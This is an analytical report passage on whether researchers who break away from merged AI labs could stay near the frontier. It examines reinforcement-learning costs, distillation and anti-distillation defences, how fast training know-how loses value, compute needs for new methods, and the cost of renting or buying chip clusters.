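If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

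Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are wrong, because they all score zero. Practice on easier problems can help the model solve harder ones, but the base model has to succeed occasionally for the process to start. A group that downloads a base model therefore takes on its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

Prime Intellect trained its small INTELLECT-1 from scratch over the internet, but a year later it built on an existing model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started from the base version of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The work, including trial runs, took two months on 512 H200 chips in a single cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $1.5 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on research computing in a little over an hour in early 2026.

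Prime Intellect first fine-tuned the model on about 217 billion tokens of examples, mostly reasoning generated by an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, so INTELLECT-3 is also a product of distillation. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems in mathematics, code, science and logic, along with software repairs and web research. Three-quarters of the chips generated answers while the rest updated the weights. Each reinforcement learning step took about 25 minutes and would have cost about $400 at the same rental rate.

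| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA (science) | MMLU-Pro (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 88.0 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 81.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (same base, Zhipu's further training) | 82.0 | 61.5 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (source of the examples) | 73.4 | 62.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| GLM-4.6 (Zhipu's next model) | 90.3 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 83.1 |

In Prime Intellect's own tests, INTELLECT-3 beat Zhipu's model, which shares its base, on every test reported, and beat DeepSeek's much larger model in mathematics and coding. A student model can evidently outperform its teacher on tasks that it can practise and a program can check. INTELLECT-3 barely improved on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and stayed behind the larger models there. This fits the idea that a base model's size and training text largely determine how much it knows, although the eight-point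 gain on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, fits less well.

Prime Intellect stopped training while scores were still rising, so more compute would probably have produced a better model. But Zhipu had already released GLM-4.6, which has more than three times as many parameters and scored higher on all four tests in the table. The published comparison includes only open-weight models, so it provides no evidence that this route reaches the frontier.

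### Distillation

In the strict sense, distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Most people now use the word more loosely, for training on text the teacher generates, which outsiders can collect without access to the model's weights.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, including four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI gives these scores:

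| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute this saves depends heavily on the test. By the earlier rule of thumb, training a base with 7 billion active parameters takes about a fifth as much compute as training R1's base on the same amount of text. The 7-billion-parameter student's score was 95 per cent of R1's on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 69 per cent of R1's on GPQA. The smallest student scored 33.8 per cent on GPQA, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

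The distilled models needed little data. Epoch calculates that DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of the text in V3's main training run. Epoch also says in a footnote that the distilled models learned from R1's probabilities, but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning on a set of examples, which fits the count better. According to the same analysis, the small models did better after distillation than after the same reinforcement learning applied directly. This may be because a small model rarely solves hard problems by itself, so reinforcement learning gives it few successes to learn from.

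These results come from a few mathematics and science tests. To judge the saving across broader skills, Epoch looked at Ai2's Olmo 3 and at OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distils from its larger ones. The mini models probably have several times fewer parameters, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch guesses from these comparisons that the saving is severalfold, but calls the evidence patchy.

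Epoch gives four caveats to its guess. Smaller students lose more of what their teacher can do, and Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers care about and worse elsewhere, and OpenAI's mini models are often weaker at recalling facts. The leaders could keep their strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers. And learning to reason across many kinds of tasks usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so the student's developer still needs chips. INTELLECT-3, for example, outperformed its teacher only after thousands of chip-hours of this training.

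### The dispute over copying

Customers of the leading laboratories can in principle train their own models on the answers they receive, though the laboratories' terms forbid using them to build competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Epoch estimates that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students.

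Anthropic said the Chinese firms' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in that conclusion, since it supports export controls and doesn't want people to read Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. According to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), China's commerce ministry replied in July that American accusations of this kind had no basis in fact or law, and that American companies distil Chinese models too.

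Distillation of American models by Chinese developers is well documented, though nobody outside the companies can say how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from Claude or GPT. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal, that it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that developers still need advanced chips. American officials have nevertheless threatened to sanction firms whose copying they consider theft of intellectual property. A departing group based in the United States would face that argument in American courts, probably from the company it had left.

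The leading laboratories now make their models harder to copy. They hide the intermediate steps a model works through before answering, because those steps are especially useful as training data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a drop of around 90 to 99 per cent in the data distillers obtained. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports that in the company's own tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

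Both companies measured their own defences. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company gave a less dramatic estimate to 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, saying that data a team used to get in one attempt might now take ten, plus extra work to clean it, according to unwire.hk. Someone else in the industry told 36Kr that the defences might hurt Chinese developers more than the limits on chips.

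Hiding the reasoning may matter less than these figures suggest. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher's coding and defensive security work. The first saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the second saw what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After fine-tuning, the first student generally did better on security tests. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further reinforcement learning, the first student led only when both could use the most compute tested, and the second did better when they had less. So a group with enough chips for its own reinforcement learning could make up much of what it lost by not seeing the exact reasoning. The test covered only one field, though, and OpenAI ran it to support its case for hiding the reasoning.

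### After a merger

A consolidated entity could close off distillation from its best models by not selling access to them. Even if it sold access, any group it shut out would have no comparable seller to turn to. Today a developer shut out by one laboratory can turn to another. Epoch cites analyses of the words that different models overuse, which suggest that DeepSeek moved from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's, though Epoch isn't sure how much weight the analyses deserve.

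The entity could do very little about what is already public. Thousands of people have copies of the open weights, and large collections of model-written reasoning, like those Prime Intellect used, are also free to download. Licences would seldom be an obstacle. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen among those that anyone may modify and sell. Newer licences are stricter. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell Kimi K3 as a service once they pass $20 million in revenue, and Zhipu requires a security review for GLM-5.3 from companies above $10 billion. A new group would be too small for either rule to apply, and courts have not tested most such terms.

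If nobody released a stronger base model, the published ones would fall behind. In the earlier illustration, the leader's compute grew fourfold and its methods became twice as efficient each year. A group that trains its own models can use the better methods, but they can't improve the main training run of an old base, which is already finished. The leader's newest base would have eight times the effective compute of the old one after a year and 64 times after two. By the scaling law that Anthropic's founders worked on at OpenAI, its loss would be about 10 per cent lower after one year and 19 per cent lower after two.

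Further training would make up for some of this. DeepSeek's V3 line gained 13 points on Epoch's index in a year, while the best models have been gaining roughly 11 a year, so a base can keep pace for a year. But DeepSeek published V3 just before it trained the model to reason, and that gain came only once. A base downloaded in 2026 comes from a developer that already knows how to add reasoning, so the group could not expect a second improvement of that size unless someone found another method as good.

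The table below shows how this could affect the lag, starting from five months, which is about the middle of recent estimates. Each row assumes a value for the share of the leader's progress that further training recovers.

| Supply of base models | Progress recovered by further training | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new base | None | 17 months | 29 months |
| No new base | Half | 11 months | 17 months |
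| No new base | All in the first year, none in the second | 5 months | 17 months |
| Foreign firms keep releasing | Roughly as now | 5 to 9 months | 5 to 9 months |

The nine months in the last row is the projection in Tom's Hardware.

An ageing base model would matter less to a group with money and permission to buy chips. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about $8 million in H100 time at the prices used earlier, so a group with a few hundred million dollars could train a replacement many times over if its researchers were as skilled at it as Moonshot's. On a hundred of the illustrative chips from the start of the report, the same run would take nearly two years. A group limited to that many chips would benefit far more from a public base model and would be hurt most if new ones stopped being released.

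New models to build on come mainly from China. Lambert's timeline lists 18 important open-weight models released between February 2023 and August 2026, with no gap longer than six months. Meta made four of the first eight, but Chinese companies made nine of the ten released since January 2025. The only American model among those ten was OpenAI's gpt-oss. The list is selective and omits, for example, Mistral's recent models. Still, merging the American laboratories would not by itself stop most of the releases that a departing group would want to build on.

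Companies change their minds about releasing weights. According to Epoch, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but Meta then moved towards closed ones. Lambert's lecture lists an open version of Meta's Muse Spark, so Meta has partly moved back. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, including the larger Qwen 4, according to Tom's Hardware. Baidu began publishing its models after DeepSeek's success with R1. A foreign government could also stop its companies from releasing weights, either on its own or as part of an international project like the one Forethought proposes.

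Foreign releases may also depend on the American laboratories. If Anthropic is right about how much the Chinese firms rely on Claude, an entity that closed its models would slow the open models too, and the group would fall behind even if it never distilled anything itself. It is too early to tell from the results so far. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model of the autumn, just over three weeks after Anthropic announced its new defences, so if Moonshot trained it on American outputs, it may well have collected most of them before the defences took full effect.

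## What knowledge do researchers take with them, and what is it worth without large experiments?

A group that builds on public models has the same starting point as anyone else who downloads them, so any advantage would have to come from what its members learned at their old employer. Some of that knowledge would help anywhere, but much of it is about training at a scale the group probably couldn't afford.

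### What goes and what stays

| Part of a laboratory's advantage | Does it leave with the researcher? | What a small group could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe: the model's design, settings and order of training stages | Mostly, though not every exact number | Reuse it, with settings adjusted for smaller models |
| Failed experiments | Yes, those the person ran or heard about | Avoid repeating them |
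| Judgement about what will scale | Yes | Use it mainly to plan large runs |
| Code | No | Rewrite it |
| Training data and practice tasks | No, only the methods for making them | Make them again, or train on a stronger model's outputs |
| Weights | No | Download an open model |
| Chips | No | Buy or rent them |

Most people who work on a leading model know one part of the recipe well. A team that leaves together therefore brings more of the recipe to a new company than any one company would get if the members went to different ones. Anthropic's founders knew an unusually large share of the recipe, because between them they had worked out the scaling laws and built GPT-3.

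Much of the recipe consists of settings, and finding good ones takes compute. One setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's parameters. To find good rates, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried eight rates at each of 11 sizes for each type of model. Each trial used 5 per cent of the text that a model of that size would normally need, so the eight trials together used 40 per cent as much compute as a normal run. The team then fitted a rule that predicts the best rate for any size. Someone who remembers a rule like that can skip most of the trials.

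Failures are as useful to remember as successes, and harder for outsiders to learn about, because researchers seldom publish experiments that didn't work.

Data may be the most serious loss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning better filtering of text and better material for the later training stages. If he is right, much of what looks like know-how is a collection of files. A researcher can remember how to filter text, but not the thousands of practice tasks that a laboratory has bought or built. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better data at up to threefold by 2023, but consider that figure highly uncertain.

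### What the law lets them use

The law protects files better than it protects what people remember. An employer can sue someone who copies code, data or weights, and prosecutors can bring charges. Employers have much less control over general skill, and something like a learning-rate rule is hard to classify as a skill or a trade secret. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court cannot stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know. Employers elsewhere have more power. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to non-compete terms of up to a year.

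xAI tested these limits in September 2025, when it sued OpenAI for allegedly hiring its staff to get at its source code and its methods for building data centres quickly. In February 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new one. She found that xAI had accused former employees of taking material without showing that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong. A departing group would be in a weaker position than OpenAI was, because the people accused of taking secrets and the company using them would be the same.

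A merger could also change what researchers may legally reuse. If the merged organization worked under government secrecy, as Aschenbrenner expects, a researcher who reused a classified method could face prison, even when working only from memory.

### How long the knowledge stays useful

Knowledge of the frontier loses value as the frontier moves. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how quickly. Better methods for the main training run cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year, and one estimate for all methods together is a tenth. If a researcher learned nothing after leaving, the time it would take for the old recipe to become half as efficient as the leader's would be:

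months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

That is under eight months if the yearly improvement is threefold, and under four months if it is tenfold. DeepMind's non-competes, which last up to a year, would cover most of the period in which the knowledge was worth protecting.

In practice the knowledge would lose value more slowly, because the group would keep doing research, reading papers and studying open models. Some of it also lasts much longer. The transformer, for example, dates from 2017. Knowledge of the sizes, settings and proportions of a particular generation of models goes out of date much sooner.

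The scaling laws that Anthropic's founders took with them turned out to be partly wrong. Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues had advised developers to use extra compute mostly to make models larger. In 2022 DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the number of parameters, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Researchers later traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in Kaplan's experiments. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a developer who kept to the old advice would have needed about 3.7 times as much compute at the scale of typical notable models in 2023. OpenAI's best knowledge in 2020 was useful for about two years, until DeepMind corrected it with a larger set of experiments.

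### Can a small group still find new methods?

If old knowledge loses value, the group has to discover new methods. Barnett (2025) found in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that many important methods took very little compute to develop. He was studying whether a cap on compute would slow research as well as training. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to restrict AI development.

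Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the main training runs of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those that came from earlier models in the two series. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it and added up the compute used by every model trained for that paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. The table converts some of his figures into H100s, using his count of about 10^15 operations a second per chip. The last column instead assumes that each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, as in the report's earlier estimates.

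| Innovation | What it does | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s | Time to repeat on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9×10^18 | 0.02 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of the network | 4×10^19 | 0.09 | 3.5 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside the network stable | 1.4×10^20 | 0.15 | 12 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Makes better use of a chip's memory | 6.2×10^20 | 2.5 | about 2 days |
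| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a large model among many chips | Negligible | 50 | Eight chips would be too few |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these do the same mathematics faster, so the inventors didn't have to train a model to see whether the result was as good. They did briefly need enough chips to check that the method worked on a large system.

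Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

But innovations are getting more expensive. Among those that needed more than negligible compute, the compute needed to develop one grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (plausible range 1.9 to 3.4). The compute that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of developing a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would need about ten years to do that many operations.

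At $2 per chip-hour, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so a group that raised $500 million could pay for hundreds of projects of that size. Even one would be out of reach for a group with only a few dozen chips.

Barnett's figures understate the compute needed to develop a successful idea. He counted only the compute in published papers, which describe the ideas that worked. He also counted only the first paper on each innovation, although other people may later have used much more compute to check that the method still worked in larger models. He could not include secret methods from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or anything from the later training stages. Someone who knew which ideas had failed could avoid some of this uncounted compute, and researchers under a cap could also get more from their chips by stopping unpromising tests early or running the chips for longer.

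### Methods that are worth more at large scale

Barnett counted innovations but didn't measure how much each one helped. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, measured this and found that a few changes account for most of the progress.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by testing the methods behind it. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings had suggested a factor of 21.7, so the methods partly overlap. Even with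 published estimates for better data, better tokens and networks that activate only some of their parameters at a time, the total was a factor of about 76.

They thought the missing gains might appear only in larger models. To check, they trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs, the standard language-model design before 2017, with up to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate for each design and fitted a curve to the best results, where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid:

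transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute a developer can save by switching from an LSTM to a transformer, and the saving grows in proportion to C^0.28:

| Compute for the LSTM (FLOP) | Saving from switching to a transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 times |
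| 10^18 | 26 times |
| 10^20 | 94 times |
| 10^22 | 340 times |

The change to Chinchilla scaling also saves more at larger scale. At the typical compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 352 to the transformer and 3.7 to Chinchilla scaling, out of a total improvement of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct. For a developer who stayed at 10^16 FLOP, methods improved only about twentyfold over the decade, less than chips did.

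These results imply that frontier knowledge is worth less to a small group with little compute. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the group would get about half the saving from a method that scales as the transformer does, because 10^0.28 is 1.9. With a hundredth, it would get a little over a quarter. The group may also be unable to tell which of its own new ideas would scale, because Chinchilla scaling barely helps small models, and an idea could in principle make small models worse and large ones better.

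The transformer is also an example of a method that took little compute to invent. By Barnett's count, its inventors used eight chips and 4×10^19 FLOP, yet it accounts for 72 per cent of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. A small group could well discover something as important, but it would gain less from the discovery than a laboratory with more compute that read the paper.

The experiments behind these conclusions were very small. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final ones in three days on eight V100 chips and extrapolated their curves tens of thousands of times beyond the largest model they trained. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, their total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, although most of the progress would still come from the two scale-dependent changes. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling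 transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. The study ends in 2023, before reasoning models, so it doesn't cover the secrets that researchers take with them today, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how many of those depend on scale.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest another explanation for it. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were increasing their compute every year and were looking for methods to suit. They describe an extreme case in which capability C depends on the quality of the algorithms, A, and training compute, T:

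C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. A group with few chips would soon reach that limit if it kept working on the leaders' methods. It might do better to look for methods that suit small training runs, as some university researchers do. Barnett also expects a shortage of chips to change what people invent. A departing group could do the same, but its members would have developed their judgement by working on the leaders' methods.

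### Most compute goes to experiments

Laboratories use much more compute to work out how to train a model than to train it. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not final training runs or serving users. Cunningham and colleagues give Epoch's estimate as 90 per cent of research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final runs. Experiments here include all training that did not directly produce a released model.

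Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (March 2026) reports that final runs were a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Zhipu, as at OpenAI. MiniMax and Zhipu had disclosed their compute spending before selling shares. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, which fits the idea that companies copying the leaders need fewer experiments, but Zhipu did not, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar split for Olmo 3.

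These shares also give a rough upper limit on the value of perfect knowledge. Suppose the leader uses 100 units of compute on research and development, including 10 on the final run. A departing group that remembered the result of every experiment could repeat the run with 10 units. Its knowledge would make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but only for that one model. By the time the group finished, the leader would probably be well into the next model, and the group would have no remembered experiments to guide its own next model.

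Anthropic's early history fits this pattern on a smaller scale, since it built Claude 3 Opus with much less total compute than OpenAI had. But its founders had left OpenAI more than three years earlier, so most of the knowledge they used must have come from later work.

No real group would reach the upper limit. Its members would remember only some of the experiments, and some of the leader's experimental compute went towards later models or produced training data that stayed behind. The figures from MiniMax and Zhipu don't show how much of the cost an insider would avoid, because those companies lack the inside knowledge of failures that former staff would have.

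### Can good researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists have mostly studied this question because of the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research so well that years of progress take months. The supply of researchers would then grow enormously while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed, so progress would accelerate only if more thinking could make up for limited experiments. A departing group would be in a similar position, with skilled people but few chips.

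Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining two inputs:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is well above 1, researchers can make up for limited compute by designing better experiments and running fewer of them. When σ is close to 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so adding researchers without adding compute doesn't help.

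The difference matters a great deal to a team with a tenth of the leader's compute. The figures below assume equal weights, so that γ is one half:

| σ | Research effort with as many researchers as the leader | Researchers needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46 per cent | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32 per cent | 10 times as many |
| Close to 0 | 10 per cent | No number is enough |

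Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, then σ is probably high. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58, which favours a small group because it suggests that researchers can make up for some missing compute.

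They then tried another version, in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. The cost of these experiments rose faster than salaries, because the best models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that researchers can't do without these experiments. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

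The two estimates disagree so much because they rest on different assumptions about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and the data can't settle which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations from four companies. They knew total staff but not how many were researchers, and they filled many gaps in the salary data from job advertisements. They also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch estimates that experiments took nine times as much compute as final training runs that year, partly because it counts much more training as experiments than the press report did. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu say that a changing ratio could make the estimate based on large experiments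 badly wrong.

Later work has not resolved the dispute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch's view that nobody has a good estimate, and that other industries usually need both inputs together. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) agrees that a fixed stock of chips would limit how many experiments can run at once, but finds workarounds plausible. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed. Their group includes senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, who see far better data than outsiders do. They note that researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, but that tests at low compute may still reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

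Experiments may not need to grow as fast as the largest training runs. Barnett found that the compute behind new methods grew about 2.5 times a year, while Cunningham and colleagues put the growth in training compute at four to five times a year. If every useful experiment had to be a fixed fraction of the largest run, the two rates should have been about equal. This evidence is weak because Barnett counted only the compute in the first paper on each method, and expensive large-scale tests often come later.

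Departing researchers' judgement about scale might substitute for some of the compute they lack. Whitfill and Wu model this judgement as a multiplier. If someone can reliably predict the result of a full-sized experiment from one a thousandth the size, the same compute gives a thousand times as many useful experiments. A group that could predict from experiments a tenth the size that the leader's staff needed could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. But the staff who stayed would have had the same training, and they could keep checking their predictions against new large runs.

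The argument about σ also matters less for a realistic departing group than for the companies in the study, because the group would be short of researchers as well as compute. If it had 200 researchers and a tenth of the compute of a leader with 4,000 researchers, then with the same equal weights its research effort would be about 7 per cent of the leader's if σ is 2.58 or 1, and about 5 per cent if σ is close to 0. Easy substitution helps whoever has the most researchers, which after a merger would almost certainly be the consolidated entity.

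A small team would progress at more than 5 to 7 per cent of the leader's pace, because thousands of researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for results. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising effort to a power of 1 or less. With an illustrative power of one half, the team would progress at 22 to 27 per cent of the leader's pace. Forethought's worry that merged projects would be bureaucratic and have fewer ideas also suggests that large groups are less efficient.

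AI systems that do research could shift the balance back towards compute, because a company with more chips can run more of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as they do today, a single leading developer could run enough of them to do the work of at least millions of top researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that continues, the leader could use its chips to match the research skill that is a talented group's main advantage.

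People still seem to be better than AI agents at finding improvements once the easy ones are gone. The research organisation METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but gained almost nothing after the first few thousand dollars spent on a run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The result comes from one task and a single agent run, so it is weak evidence about how long the human advantage will last.

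### What the knowledge is worth to someone with chips

A company with plenty of chips and weaker methods would gain far more from the same knowledge, because a better method improves every chip it applies to. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that yearly progress is 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale, though the revised paper suggests nearer 2.1 for the larger models. The table shows how much extra compute would bring the same benefit as catching up on a leader's methods, both for a small group and for a developer that spends as much on research computing as Anthropic did in early 2026, if each had to buy it.

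| Recipient | Research compute per year | Value of a one-year lead in methods | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | $100 million | $50 million | $14 million |
| Developer at Anthropic's scale | $12 billion | $18 billion | $4.3 billion |

The four-month column is probably more realistic, given how quickly other laboratories have reproduced published breakthroughs. Both columns are upper limits because they assume that the recipient knew none of the methods beforehand and could immediately apply them to all its work. At 2.1 times a year, the large developer's figures fall to about $13 billion and $3.4 billion.

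Even a small fraction of those sums would explain why big companies offer so much for individual researchers. It also suggests that a departing group could influence the frontier more by joining or advising a company with chips than by training its own models. Epoch AI cites research on other industries in which a 10 per cent rise in spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2 to 3 per cent. Ideas spread between competitors, but a company benefits much less from its competitors' research than from its own.

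xAI's quick rise is the best example of what experienced researchers can do with a very large cluster. Amazon is a less encouraging one. It hired much of Adept's team in 2024, yet its open model of December 2026 was about six months behind. David Luan, Adept's founder, had left OpenAI years before GPT-4, so Amazon may have bought knowledge that was already old. A company that hired a whole team straight from the consolidated entity would get something more current, and would have perhaps a year to use it.

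## Could a breakaway group be kept from frontier compute?

No American or European law stops people who have just left a leading laboratory from renting as many AI chips as they can pay for. Governments could change that, but for now the main obstacle is price.

### What a cluster costs

Nvidia's B300 is one of the fastest chips a newcomer can rent. Its market price was about $10.85 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius has charged $9.50 since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

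A group buying its own hardware would probably choose Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. In June the research firm Bernstein put the price of a rack of 72 Rubin chips at about $9.1 million, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The chips account for less than half of that, and memory, storage and networking make up most of the rest. Including the building and its power equipment, Bernstein's total is about $47 billion per gigawatt. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a similar figure of $50 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*.

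| Chips | Renting B300s for a year | Time for them to do 10^27 FLOP | Buying Rubin chips, with building and power systems | Power needed | Time for them to do 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $95 million | 32 years | $185 million | 4 megawatts | 9 years |
| 10,000 | $950 million | 3 years | $1.8 billion | 39 megawatts | 11 months |
| 100,000 | $9.5 billion | 4 months | $18.5 billion | 390 megawatts | 5 weeks |

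The times assume that a B300 sustains 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier estimates, and that a Rubin chip sustains 3.5 times as many, which is Bernstein's ratio of the two generations' peak speeds. Training runs seldom get the full benefit of a faster chip, so the Rubin times are optimistic. The rents are probably higher than a group would pay under a contract of several years, though a new group may not be able to sign one.

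Safe Superintelligence, the best funded of the neolabs, could rent 100,000 B300s for about ten months if it spent its entire $8 billion on them, leaving nothing for salaries. Mirendil and Discovery Loop, with $1.2 billion each, could each rent about 12,600 for a year. That would be enough for one training run the size of Grok 3's, but would leave no money for the experiments needed to prepare for it. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

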